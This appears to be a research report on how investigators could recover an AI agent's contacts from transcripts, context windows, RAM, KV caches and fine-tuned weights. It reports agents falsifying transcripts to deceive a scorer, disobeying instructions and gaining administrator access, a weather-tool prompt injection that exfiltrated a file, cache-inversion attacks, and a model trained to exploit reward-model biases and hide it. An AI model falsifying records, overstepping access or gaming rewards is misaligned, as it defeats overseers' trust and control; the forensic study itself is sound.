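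### Falsified transcripts

Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. At least 96 of them recorded something other than what had happened. All the examples the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. The researchers expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed some cases.

The agents were preparing to deceive an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, though OpenAI was not using such a scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about changing transcripts was about the scorer, never a human investigator. Even so, the incident weakens the assumption that an agent's transcript accurately records its actions, particularly if the agent has some access to the software that produces the transcript.

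A false entry is easier to detect when other records cover the same event. A message at OpenAI could appear on the board and in the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read it. Hugging Face also had its own account of the attack. For a payment to Agnes, investigators could compare the agent's transcript with the payment company's records and whatever she had on her phone.

Such comparisons work best when the agent could not have altered the second record. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion or editing of messages on the board, and no case in which an agent had changed earlier parts of its transcript, but they could not rule out either. By 19 July agents had obtained administrator access to the computers running Artifactory, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day.

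### Why these records survived

These cases are a biased sample, because each became known through records that somebody could obtain. The attacker in the OALABS case put his agents on a machine whose owner could copy them. The hackers in the Cisco Talos collection and the Aur0ra affiliate left files exposed online. OpenAI controlled most of the systems its agents were using. An operator who encrypted the disk and deleted every session might never appear in a published investigation. Nobody can tell from these cases how often an agent's records survive, or how often investigators find a machine with nothing useful on it.

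Careless people also made some of the investigations easier. The attacker who showed Claude his résumé treated the agent as an ordinary office tool and apparently did not consider who might read the session later. His name was in the records because he was giving the instructions. In the hypothetical case, the agent gives the instructions, and investigators want the names of the people who receive them, who might use false names from the beginning.

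None of these cases is known to involve an AI that recruited people and directed them for its own ends. In the OALABS, Cisco Talos and Aur0ra cases, humans set the goals. The agents at OpenAI disobeyed their instructions and organised one another, but they were trying to pass a test, and they recruited other AI systems, not people.

An AI recruiter would still need somewhere outside the weights to keep names and tasks, especially if several agents worked together. But it might choose that place more carefully than the people in these cases did.

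## How much fits in the context, and what is left of it after a seizure?

An agent's context can easily hold a list of 40 people, but not months of correspondence with them. In the hypothetical operation, the agent and its contacts produce 20,000 tokens of messages a day, which would fill a context window of one million tokens in 50 days. Over 26 weeks they would exchange 3.64 million tokens, more than three and a half times the window's capacity. The 40 profiles would take up only 2 per cent of the window, leaving room for the complete correspondence with ten of the people.

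Leading models now commonly have a context window of one million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives that figure for both Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra has a window of 1.05 million tokens but accepts at most 922,000 as input, a limit the correspondence would reach after 46 days. A model that Anthropic released in November 2025 has a window of 200,000 tokens, which the correspondence would fill in ten days.

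A real context window would fill sooner, because instructions, tool results and reasoning also take up space. Operators may keep the context short to save money. OpenAI doubles its input price for Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, and the correspondence would pass that length on its 14th day.

### Finding one name in a full window

A model may overlook text that is in its context. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that, with one million tokens of text, Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent on MRCR v2, a test of finding information in a long text, and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent. A later announcement, Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*, gives 78.3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

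Short, clearly labelled records are easier for a model to find. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token window with up to 7,000 invented drug measurements and asked for exact values. The model answered almost every question correctly, even when the facts took up 97.5 per cent of the window. At about 7,400 facts, the text no longer fitted and the model could not answer any questions. The tests were small, with at most 30 questions per run, but Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival way of storing facts, so they had no incentive to exaggerate how well the context worked.

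The model did much worse on questions that required two facts, answering only 6 of 19 correctly with 500 facts in the context. An agent with 40 profiles in its context could therefore probably find Agnes's phone number, but might fail to identify who collected the parcel she left in the locker. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often miss facts in the middle of a long context, although Zahn and Chana saw no such effect with their labelled records. Investigators searching the text directly would not depend on the model to find these facts.

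### What compaction removes

When the context is nearly full, most harnesses compact it by asking the model for a summary and continuing from that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90 to 95 per cent of the window. With a million-token window and a 95 per cent trigger, the first compaction would come on day 48. A remark that Agnes made in the first week would have to survive about three summaries to remain in the context at the end of the operation, or about 19 with a 200,000-token window.

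Compression easily loses exact details. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts into about 3,000 characters, roughly one thirty-seventh of the original length. Using the summary, Claude answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12. This result may be too favourable, since 3,000 characters can hold only about 50 of the facts in full. In a second test, Sonnet 4.5 recalled none of the facts after compression to a fifth of their length. Three other models recalled 15 per cent or less after compression to a tenth.

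A list of 40 names and phone numbers could take up less than 1,000 tokens, so it might still survive, depending on what the model includes in the summary. Salle and colleagues found that compaction tends to keep what an agent can read again from disk and to lose instructions that exist only in the conversation. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

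Agnes's refusal to work on Tuesdays is the first kind of instruction. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 similar constraints through a long conversation and summarised it repeatedly. On average, 91 per cent of the constraints survived one summary, 62 per cent survived two and 46 per cent survived three. The model gave no sign that it had lost any. An agent that lost Agnes's constraint in this way might book her for a Tuesday.

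Summaries can also introduce errors. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts. Partway through each task, a model summarised the context to about a tenth of its length, and the agent then continued. Across the twelve models tested as summarisers, the agent finished an average of 56.7 per cent of the tasks, and it finished 68.5 per cent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some summaries omitted work the agent had already done, while others turned tentative evidence into conclusions. A summary could likewise change "Agnes may know the night guard" to "Agnes knows the night guard". Investigators who recover only a summary should therefore treat it as a second-hand account.

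They also cannot reverse the compaction, because different histories can produce the same summary. *KVMem* (2026) expresses this as C(H₁) = C(H₂) with H₁ ≠ H₂, where C is the compaction step and H₁ and H₂ are two histories. For example, "The agent paid Agnes twice in March" is a correct summary of many combinations of dates and amounts.

The original text may still be on disk, since harnesses such as OpenClaw keep a transcript that compaction does not shorten. Salle and colleagues also tested a method that saves the whole context to a file before each compaction and gives the file's location in the summary. Another method, pruning, deletes old tool results but keeps the requests. After pruning, the context might show that the agent had opened a list of couriers, but not who was on it.

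### Where the context is while the agent runs

The harness keeps the text of the context in working memory (RAM) on the machine that runs the agent. The KV cache is usually in the memory of a GPU, the processor that runs the model, and that GPU may belong to a provider in another country.

| Copy of the context | Where it is | What happens when the seized machine loses power |
|---|---|---|
| Text held by the harness | RAM of the seized machine | Disappears, apart from any parts the operating system has copied to disk |
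| KV cache of a model run locally | GPU memory of the seized machine | Disappears, unless the software has saved it to disk |
| Cache of a model run by a provider | The provider's servers | Remains for a while, then expires |
| Transcripts and notes | Disk of the seized machine, or a remote host | Remain |

An operating system copies RAM to disk when memory runs short or a computer hibernates, so pieces of a conversation can survive on disk by accident. Operators also deliberately move KV caches to ordinary RAM or other storage when the caches don't fit in GPU memory. *LMCache* (2025), a paper on software for managing KV caches, found from users' data that they increasingly outgrow that memory.

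A provider's cache may expire before investigators can send a legal request. Anthropic, for example, sells caching for five minutes or one hour. If the provider has also logged requests to the model as text, those logs could last longer and would be easier to read.

### Rebuilding tool calls from RAM

Investigators can recover some of an agent's activity from RAM even when the agent has left no logs on disk. *With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the digital forensics conference DFRWS, presents a technique called MCPRecon. It relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP messages have a fixed structure, including an ID number that links each request to its reply.

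MCPRecon starts with a copy of the machine's RAM and works as follows:

1. It identifies the programs that may have run the agent or its tools, and extracts their memory.
2. It searches that memory for labels that occur in MCP messages, and cuts out the text around each one.
3. It discards fragments that do not have the structure of a valid message.
4. It pairs requests with replies that have the same ID, and puts the pairs in order of their IDs.

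If the agent had paid Agnes through an MCP tool, the recovered request might contain her name, her account number and the amount. The tool's reply would show whether the payment went through.

Satter and colleagues tested the technique on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with 8 gigabytes of RAM. They used two agents, Codex and GitHub Copilot, with tools that supplied weather forecasts and programming documentation. Each of six combinations of agent and tool received three prompts, one asking what tools were available and two asking the agent to use them. When each combination ran separately, MCPRecon recovered the messages for all 18 prompts. When all six ran on the same machine and the researchers copied its memory only once, afterward, MCPRecon recovered the messages for 12.

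The researchers think later activity had probably overwritten some messages, so a missing message does not prove that the agent never made the request. An agent that had run for months would have overwritten far more, and its RAM would probably hold more about the past few hours than about an errand in March. The recovered messages may also lack dates, because the protocol does not require them. An MCP trace would not include messages to Agnes sent through another kind of connection, although a plain search of the same memory for her name might find fragments.

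The team also set up an attack in which a malicious weather service told an agent to read a file and hide its contents in a second weather request. Two of the four models tested, Composer 1 and Gemini 3 Flash, did so. The user saw only a note that the agent had read the file and a slightly unusual weather query. In such a case, investigators could use the messages in RAM to see what the agent had sent.

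### Recovering text from a KV cache

A KV cache consists of numbers, but someone with the right model can often turn them back into text. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, demonstrated what they call a collision attack, which recovers one token at a time:

tᵢ = argminₜ D(Kᵢ, K(t | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here Kᵢ is the seized cache entry at position i. K(t | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the entry that the investigator's own copy of the model computes for a candidate token t, given the tokens recovered so far. D is the distance between the two entries, and the attack picks the token with the smallest distance. If the recovered text ends in "Agnes", the software tries likely next tokens until one produces almost the same numbers as the seized entry, then moves to the next position.

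Luo and colleagues tried this on 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they had the exact weights and had calibrated the attack on known text, they recovered the input almost perfectly from a single layer of the cache. When they used the public base version of a model that someone had trained further, the text they recovered from the first layer scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity to the original, but text from a middle layer scored only 0.26. With the weights of a different model, the scores fell below 0.1.

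They also tried attaching the cache to the model and instructing it to "Repeat the previous content." The average similarity was 0.58. An investigator might learn from such an answer that the agent had discussed a delivery, but could not rely on any phone number in it. Matching the cached numbers directly worked much better than questioning the model.

Encryption would prevent these attacks, but Luo and colleagues write that operators almost always leave KV caches unencrypted because encrypting them would slow the service. They proposed a faster defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the entries. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) reports recovering all the tokens, though not necessarily in order, from caches protected by KV-Cloak in a test on 3,000 real prompts.

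These experiments used caches that the researchers had produced themselves. A seized GPU might contain only fragments, and the collision attack would struggle if the beginning of the text was missing, since each guess depends on the earlier tokens. There appears to be no published case of investigators recovering a suspect's conversation from a KV cache. Investigators have no reason to attempt this if the text is also in RAM or on disk.

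### Latent memory

An agent could deliberately keep such numbers instead of text. Researchers call this latent memory, and it can be saved KV caches or shorter lists of numbers into which a model has compressed text. A person who opened the files would find no names. To interpret the numbers, investigators would need the model that produced them, or one very close to it, so they should preserve the exact version of the weights with the files.

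Services often save KV caches to run faster, but the software usually keeps the text as well. Systems that keep latent memory as the only record of a conversation seem to be mostly confined to research. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng et al., 2026) describes text as the dominant form of memory for agents that hold conversations. It argues that latent memory is harder to update, control and interpret, which makes it a poor fit for facts that keep changing. If Agnes changed her phone number, for example, a saved cache might need recomputing from the place where the old number appears.

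The size of the KV cache is another obstacle. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Luo and colleagues attacked, has 32 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 131,000 bytes per token. The full correspondence with 40 people would take up about 477 gigabytes as a KV cache, compared with roughly 15 megabytes as text.

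Compression would reduce the size but could lose exact details, as a written summary does. Some models compress as they process text, replacing the growing cache with a recurrent state, a set of numbers updated with each token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) shows that a saved state can reveal private facts from an earlier conversation, even to an observer with only a partial and noisy view of it. Latent memory therefore makes names harder to read, but does not reliably hide them from someone who also has the model. Tools that translate a model's activations into words, covered in a later section, might help to read this kind of storage.

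### Whether to switch a seized machine off

Investigators should usually copy the RAM before they cut the power. The copy might contain recent messages and tool calls that the agent has not saved, as well as the key to an encrypted disk. Without that key, investigators could lose access to every note and transcript on the machine, a far greater loss than the current context.

The software that copies RAM runs on the machine investigators are trying to preserve, so it can change the data there. *Assessing the Impact of Memory Acquisition on Key Windows Artifacts* (Devine, 2026) examines how much such software changes the data on disk. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, investigators may be able to avoid this problem by pausing the machine and saving its memory from outside.

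Leaving the agent running is also risky because it could warn its contacts, delete notes or overwrite the part of RAM that mentions Agnes. Disconnecting the network would stop it from messaging anyone and, if a provider runs the model, from getting any more output from the model. If the model runs on the seized machine, the agent could continue offline, so investigators would also have to suspend the harness. They should avoid restarting the agent because that could delete logs.

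If a program is deleting files and nobody can stop it, cutting the power at once is probably better. Most of the harnesses described so far keep names and messages on disk, so investigators would lose only the most recent activity. With a harness like AutoGen, which keeps conversations only in RAM, they would lose the names as well.

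## Can a list of people be written into a model's weights?

An operator can write a list of 40 people into a model's weights, and even a small adapter can hold it. This takes a deliberate act, such as a training run, because conversation alone doesn't change the weights. Researchers have stored facts about individual users this way, but the resulting models forget older facts, handle changes badly and invent details. The process can also leave the same facts in text files.

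### What the model learned before it met Agnes

A model already holds facts about many public figures from its training. Larger models hold more of them, and a model is more likely to memorise a fact that is repeated in its training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters (individual weights) to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, even after 100 passes over the data.

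The original training ended before the agent met Agnes, so facts about her errands, her payments and her refusal to work on Tuesdays could be in the weights only if someone added them afterwards.

### Four ways to add her

The most obvious way is to collect text about the 40 people and continue training all the model's weights on it, which requires enough hardware to train the whole model. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that this took far more resources than training an adapter and stored facts about a user no better.

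An adapter leaves the original weights alone. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large grids of numbers. LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, replaces such a grid W with

W + (a/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow grids that the operator trains, r is their width, known as the rank, and a is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072. The operator can save them in a separate file and load it whenever the agent runs.

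Fang and colleagues trained an adapter for each user of a simulated assistant. Applied to Agnes, their method would work as follows:

1. After each conversation, a model extracts the facts as dated sentences, such as "On 12 March, Agnes Holub said that she can no longer work on Tuesdays."
2. The model turns each sentence into questions with answers. Some ask for the fact in different words. Some contain a mistake that the answer corrects, such as "Agnes works on Tuesdays, doesn't she?" Others ask about something she never mentioned, and the answer is that the agent does not know.
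3. The model with the adapter, called the student, answers a question without seeing any notes.
4. The same model without the adapter, called the teacher, has the notes in its context. It computes how likely each possible token would have been at every point in the student's answer.
5. The software adjusts the adapter to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, then moves on to more questions.

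This is on-policy self-distillation: the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, using answers it produced on its own. For one answer, the software tries to reduce

Σᵢ KL( π_base(· | q, M, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | q, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

Here q is the question, M is the notes and y is the student's answer. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Only the teacher, π_base, receives M, so the adapter in the student, π_θ, has to make up for the missing notes.

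A third method edits the weights directly, by locating those most responsible for a fact and overwriting them. According to Fang and colleagues, this is precise, but the model deteriorates after thousands of edits. Forty profiles with ten facts each would need only 400 edits. But researchers developed these methods mainly to change facts that a model already holds, such as the name of a country's president, and a model holds nothing about Agnes to change.

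The fourth method needs a model with a writable memory table. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) uses Engram, a design associated with the Chinese company DeepSeek that adds a large table of numbers to an ordinary model. As the model processes text, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens into the addresses of rows in the table. The model reads those rows and adds αW_V e to its calculation at that point, where e is the content of the rows, W_V converts it into a form that later layers can use, and α scales the result from 0 (off) to 1 (on).

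To store Agnes's phone number, the software would:

1. choose a phrase that should trigger the number, such as "Agnes Holub's phone number is";
2. compute which rows the end of that phrase leads to, about 16 in Li's set-up;
3. work out which values in those rows would make the right number the most likely continuation;
4. write those values into the table.

The third step takes less than a millisecond with a formula. A short round of training takes about a second but gives better results. Li's basic version adjusts only the first token of the answer, so storing a whole phone number would need the longer version, which trains every token. In a test with 16 facts, each write changed the model's calculations at the trigger phrase and nowhere else in the sentence.

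Li keeps each user's rows outside the model in ordinary computer memory, and the server copies them into the table when that user sends a request. An investigator could therefore treat the rows as a kind of external memory, although nobody could read a name in them.

### How many parameters would 40 profiles need?

The 40 profiles in the hypothetical case contain 20,000 tokens. Each token from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂V bits of information, or 18 bits for a vocabulary of 262,144, which is at least as large as most models have. The profiles therefore contain at most 20,000 × 18 = 360,000 bits. The real figure would be lower because ordinary sentences are partly predictable.

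Allen-Zhu and Li estimated earlier that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites their estimate. At that rate, the profiles need 180,000 parameters, or about 0.002 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Later estimates vary, but none changes the conclusion. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Similar experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter.

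An adapter might store less per parameter than a full model because it has to work through weights it cannot change. Tan, Du and Feng tested this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), using sequences of 64 random tokens that contained 704 bits each. They measured how many fewer bits a trained model needed to encode each sequence, then added sequences until the total reduction stopped growing. On a small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 when training changed all the weights.

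| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 360,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, invented facts | 2 | 180,000 |
| Morris and colleagues, random data | 3.6 | 100,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random data | 0.8 | 450,000 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | 2.0–3.4 | 106,000–180,000 |

How much an adapter can store depends on which layers it is attached to. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small published model, an adapter on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 0.53 bits per parameter. An adapter of about the same size on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 2.27 bits per parameter. Even the smallest possible adapter (rank 1) on all the main layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B would give an operator enough room to store the 40 profiles six times over. It has 1.15 million parameters, and Tan and colleagues stored 2 bits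 in each.

Even the complete correspondence might fit in a rank-16 adapter, which has about 40 million parameters on a typical model with 7 billion parameters. The correspondence's 3.64 million tokens contain at most 65.5 million bits, which would need about 33 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

However, storing the list this way would take more space than plain text. At two bytes per parameter, 180,000 parameters take up 360 kilobytes, while the same profiles take up about 80 kilobytes as text.

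### Access to the weights

An operator whose agent uses a hosted model cannot train that model's weights directly. If a provider offers to train a model on a customer's data, the operator has to upload the list of recruits. The list would then be on the provider's servers, and investigators could ask the provider for it.

An operator with a published model and suitable hardware does not have this problem. But training usually takes more computing power than running the same model, and Fang and colleagues used Nvidia H200 processors, which are made for data centres. The harness also has to load each new adapter. None of the harnesses described in earlier sections is known to train its model on its contacts by default.

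Memory tables are harder to obtain. When Li wrote, Engram's code was available but no trained weights were, so Li trained four small Engram models from scratch, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters. An operator who wanted the abilities of a leading model would have to wait for someone to release a much larger Engram model.

### Why training on the messages is not enough

Training a model directly on the agent's message logs would probably give disappointing results. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on recent research papers and had another model grade their answers to questions about them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.2 on average when trained on the original text and 5.9 when trained on questions and answers generated from the same papers. Qwen3 8B improved less, from 4.6 to 5.4. Fang and colleagues also found that training on raw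 dialogue, or on sentences extracted from it, did little to help a model answer questions.

Reinforcement learning is even less suitable. The model produces its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training data for a task, then trained the same adapter in two ways. Ordinary training on the correct answers stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so never received a reward for one. An operator who used reinforcement learning to make a recruiter more persuasive would be unlikely to leave Agnes's phone number in its weights by accident.

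Phone numbers also have to be recalled exactly, since one wrong digit makes a number useless. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied exact recall in models that always output the most probable token. Such a model always outputs the correct token if its probability is above 0.5, but below that another token may be more probable. The model then continues from its own mistake, so the rest of the answer often goes wrong too. Average error during training can hide this problem, because a model may predict nearly every token well and still fail at the same few positions each time.

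Xu and colleagues tested this by training models on an invented phone book. After ordinary training, a rank-64 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B recalled 59 per cent of the numbers. When they concentrated the training on tokens the model was still getting wrong, an adapter of the same size recalled all of them. Qwen3 8B reached 100 per cent at that rank even with ordinary training. The Llama adapter therefore had enough room for the whole phone book, but ordinary training did not make full use of it.

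An operator could also train a separate adapter for each person. Back and colleagues found that several small adapters stored a large phone book better than one big adapter with the same total number of parameters, provided that the software always loaded the right one. In a test with research papers, software that chose the adapter by comparing the question with the stored documents did much worse than perfect selection. A recruiter could avoid loading the wrong adapter by keeping a list that links each Telegram account to an adapter file, but that list would also be a list of contacts.

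### Getting from the phone number back to Agnes

A model may recall a fact in only one direction, which Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse in 2023. They trained models on invented statements, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece of music. The models could name the piece when given the composer, but could not name the composer when given the piece. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, but when given her name, it often failed to name her son.

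The reversal curse is less serious for an operator who knows about it. Golovneva and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on reversed text alongside the original could largely overcome it, and an operator could also write questions that run in both directions. The curse does not apply to text in the context. A model with the line "Agnes Holub, courier, Mill Street locker" in its context can usually say who the Mill Street courier is.

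The direction of recall matters to investigators because they begin without the names. In the phone-book tests by Back and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, the model receives a name and has to supply the number. A perfect score shows that a model can complete an entry, but not that it can list everyone in the book. If an operation trained its agent only to recognise people who write to it, asking "Who worked for you?" could produce nothing useful even though all 40 names were in the training data.

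Combining stored facts is also difficult. Li inserted pairs of facts into an Engram model, such as who someone's doctor is and where that doctor works. The model recalled 99 per cent of the facts individually. When a question required both facts in a pair, it was right only 13 per cent of the time, unless the question ended with the trigger words for the second fact. An agent with this kind of memory might recall which locker Agnes uses and, when asked separately, the locker's address, but fail to give the address where she leaves her parcels.

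### Fang and colleagues' comparison with text

Fang and colleagues report the strongest results so far for storing memories of individual people in a model's weights. They used invented conversation histories for eight users, each with more than 100 sessions and roughly a million tokens. After each session, a 9-billion-parameter model answered questions about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers to the 1,438 questions.

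The adapters trained by self-distillation answered 59.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 47.8 per cent for a system that searched stored notes and 51.9 per cent for placing as many extracted notes as possible in the context. Adapters trained in the ordinary way on the same questions reached only 36.9 per cent, which suggests that the training method contributed a lot to earlier failures. The advantage over notes in the context shrank with a larger model of 27 billion parameters, where self-distillation scored 62.6 per cent and the notes scored 61.4 per cent.

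These figures are far below what a secret operation would need. The best adapters answered 54 per cent of simple questions about basic facts correctly. Part of the shortfall comes from strict grading and flaws in the test, since the model got only 74 per cent of those questions right even with a perfect set of notes. But an agent that got Agnes's locker wrong a third of the time would soon need to keep such details in a text file.

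The adapters also lost information over time. When Fang and colleagues repeated questions 20 sessions later, the adapters' accuracy had dropped to 39 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the system that searched notes. After 80 sessions, the adapters scored 32 per cent and the search system 40 per cent. If the agent had one session a day, its adapter would become less accurate than an ordinary search within three weeks.

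As the model forgot facts, it rarely responded that it didn't know them. The proportion of answers that the grader classed as invented or wrong rose from 33 per cent to about half, while the proportion that left out the answer stayed between 7 and 16 per cent. When asked about details that no user had given, the adapters sometimes produced exact salaries and body weights, and gave different figures when asked again. However, about a fifth of these supposed inventions were refusals to answer that the grader had misclassified.

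The model learned to answer "I don't know" almost entirely from the training questions about unrecorded details. Without them, correct responses to such questions fell from 88 per cent to less than 4 per cent in a test with ordinary training. An operator who trained an adapter only on true facts about the 40 people might therefore produce an agent that readily invented details about someone not on the list.

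*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) found a related weakness in an experiment with 50 fictional users. Adapters copied a user's style better than searching stored text did, but they were worse at recognising that a fact was missing. Switching off certain adapter weights made the model much better at recognising missing facts but worse at recalling real ones. The same weights supported both recalling real facts and inventing false ones, so an operator could not remove the inventions without also weakening recall.

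Fang and colleagues got their best result, 66.1 per cent, by combining the two kinds of memory. The software checked each answer from the adapter against a store of notes. For 62 per cent of the questions, the notes did not support the answer, so the original model answered again with the relevant notes in its context. Investigators who seized such a system would find a readable store of notes beside the adapter.

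### Changed numbers and expired arrangements

If Agnes changes her phone number, the agent has to train its adapter again, and the old number may survive or the training may damage something else. Fang and colleagues' adapters answered only 30 per cent of questions about changed facts correctly, though the notes-based systems did no better. When the researchers tried to slow forgetting by retraining the adapters on old answers, the adapters relearned outdated facts.

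Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, examined methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new material without erasing the old. With the best method, the model recalled 82 per cent of facts while they were still valid. But no method ever led the model to answer that it no longer knew a fact after the fact had expired. An agent with such a memory might keep sending parcels to the Mill Street locker after it had closed.

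Vijayvargiya and Lokesh built an adapter in which facts fade at different speeds. It has 32 columns of numbers in each layer it modifies, and each kind of fact goes into a particular pair of columns, which allows 496 combinations. A small separate network decides whether to store a fact, how strongly, and for how long. Between events, the software shrinks each column:

Bᵢ ← Bᵢ · exp(−Δt/τᵢ)

Here Δt is the number of days since the previous event, and τᵢ is the lifespan assigned to column i. A column with the shortest lifespan, 25 days, keeps about 14 per cent of its original strength after 50 days. A second adapter learns to output "Unknown" when the trace is too weak.

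This system scored 0.56 out of 1 on a test that rewarded both recalling valid facts and not repeating expired ones. The best continual-learning method scored 0.42. A retrieval system with similar computing power scored 0.50, or 0.55 when trained to manage its notes, so the adapter's lead over retrieval was small. The main test used placeholders such as FRUIT_4 instead of real words, but results with natural language were similar.

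The adapter was weak at keeping lasting facts because two facts can share a column, and each new write resets the column's lifespan. Agnes's phone number could fade early if the agent later stored a lunch appointment in the same column. Investigators might then be unable to recover some names from the final adapter, even with a perfect method for reading it.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Training an adapter on Agnes can affect answers that have nothing to do with her. An adapter takes part in every calculation, so making her phone number more likely also slightly changes how the model handles other text. On Li's largest Engram model, adapters for individual users more than tripled the average error in predicting unrelated text, while storing the same facts in the memory table raised that error by less than 0.01 per cent.

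Li repeated the adapter experiment on four stronger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that had already been trained to follow instructions. On average, the adapters improved the models' answers to indirect questions about users, and no more than 20 per cent of users got worse results. An operator could therefore add a list of people to a capable model without making it obviously worse, so investigators should not expect odd behaviour to reveal the change. Comparing the weights with the published originals, which a later section covers, is a better test.

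The memory table responds to particular words, so it misses a fact when a question ends differently from the stored phrase, unless the software has stored that wording too. Facts also begin to interfere with one another as their number grows. With 1,000 facts for a single user, the correct answer came first only 35 per cent of the time. It was among the model's top five choices more than 90 per cent of the time with up to about 300 facts. The example of ten facts for each of 40 people would require 400.

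### When would it make sense to store people in weights?

The main argument for weight memory is that it saves computation, but this favours facts that many people ask about. Once an adapter contains a fact, the model can answer without processing any notes. Fang and colleagues estimate that the savings make up for the extra work of writing the facts after about 600 questions if the alternative is to put everything in the context, or on the order of 100,000 if the alternative is a search that retrieves a few notes. Neither estimate includes the computation used for the training itself.

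The hypothetical agent and its contacts exchange 36,400 messages in six months. Even with one lookup per message, the agent would make far fewer than 100,000 lookups. Fang and colleagues suggest putting shared knowledge, such as a procedure that thousands of users follow, into weights and storing each person's details separately.

Several developments could change this. Widely used models could come with writable memory tables, which would make storing a fact almost as quick as saving a note. Harnesses could train an adapter automatically after each session. Better training methods could reduce forgetting, and Fang and colleagues' improvement from 36.9 to 59.9 per cent with the same data shows that training methods have had room to improve. If products begin to work this way, investigators will have to treat adapters and memory tables as routine evidence. An operator who wants to conceal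 what the system knows might also accept a worse memory because it is harder to read.

### What a training run leaves on the disk

To train a model on 40 people, an operator first needs a dataset about them. In Fang and colleagues' method, the dataset includes the dated sentences, the questions and the answers. Generating the questions and answers produced more than twice as much text as extracting the sentences. Agnes's name could appear dozens of times in these files, and if they survive, investigators could search for it without running the model.

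They would need to read the dataset carefully, because some of it is deliberately false. One question says Agnes works on Tuesdays so that the model learns to correct it. Another may ask for her salary only because she never mentioned one. Someone who searched the questions without reading the answers could collect wrong leads.

Training software also commonly saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from different stages of a run, so that a crash does not destroy all the progress. If an agent trains after every session, its operator might keep a series of adapters. An older adapter could still contain facts that later training overwrote or that the software allowed to fade. Investigators should therefore preserve every version, along with the exact base model it was trained on, because an adapter is of little use without that model.

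Settings files and training logs can identify that base model, the location of the dataset and the dates of each run. If the agent started the training through its own tools, its transcript may contain the commands and perhaps some of the data. The original messages may still be on the disk, since training a model on a file does not delete the file.

A careful operator could erase all of this and keep only the final adapter, or merge the adapter into the model so that no separate file remains. Investigators would then have to try to extract the names from the weights.

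## If the names were in the weights, could an audit get them out?

A weight audit, which investigates what training has put into a model, could probably show that the agent's model had learned about couriers, lockers and payments. It might also recover some of the names, but current evidence gives little reason to expect a complete and accurate list of 40 people. Researchers have often trained secrets into models for others to find, but most were a single fact or a tendency to behave in a certain way. Other researchers have extracted exact phone numbers and email addresses, usually by giving the model the text that came just before each one in its training data.

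### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe a game in which a red team gave a model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, so a bad answer can sometimes score well.

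The red team trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and research abstracts describing 52 fictional biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, and even new ones that it read about in its context, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour. The red team also trained it not to admit this when questioned.

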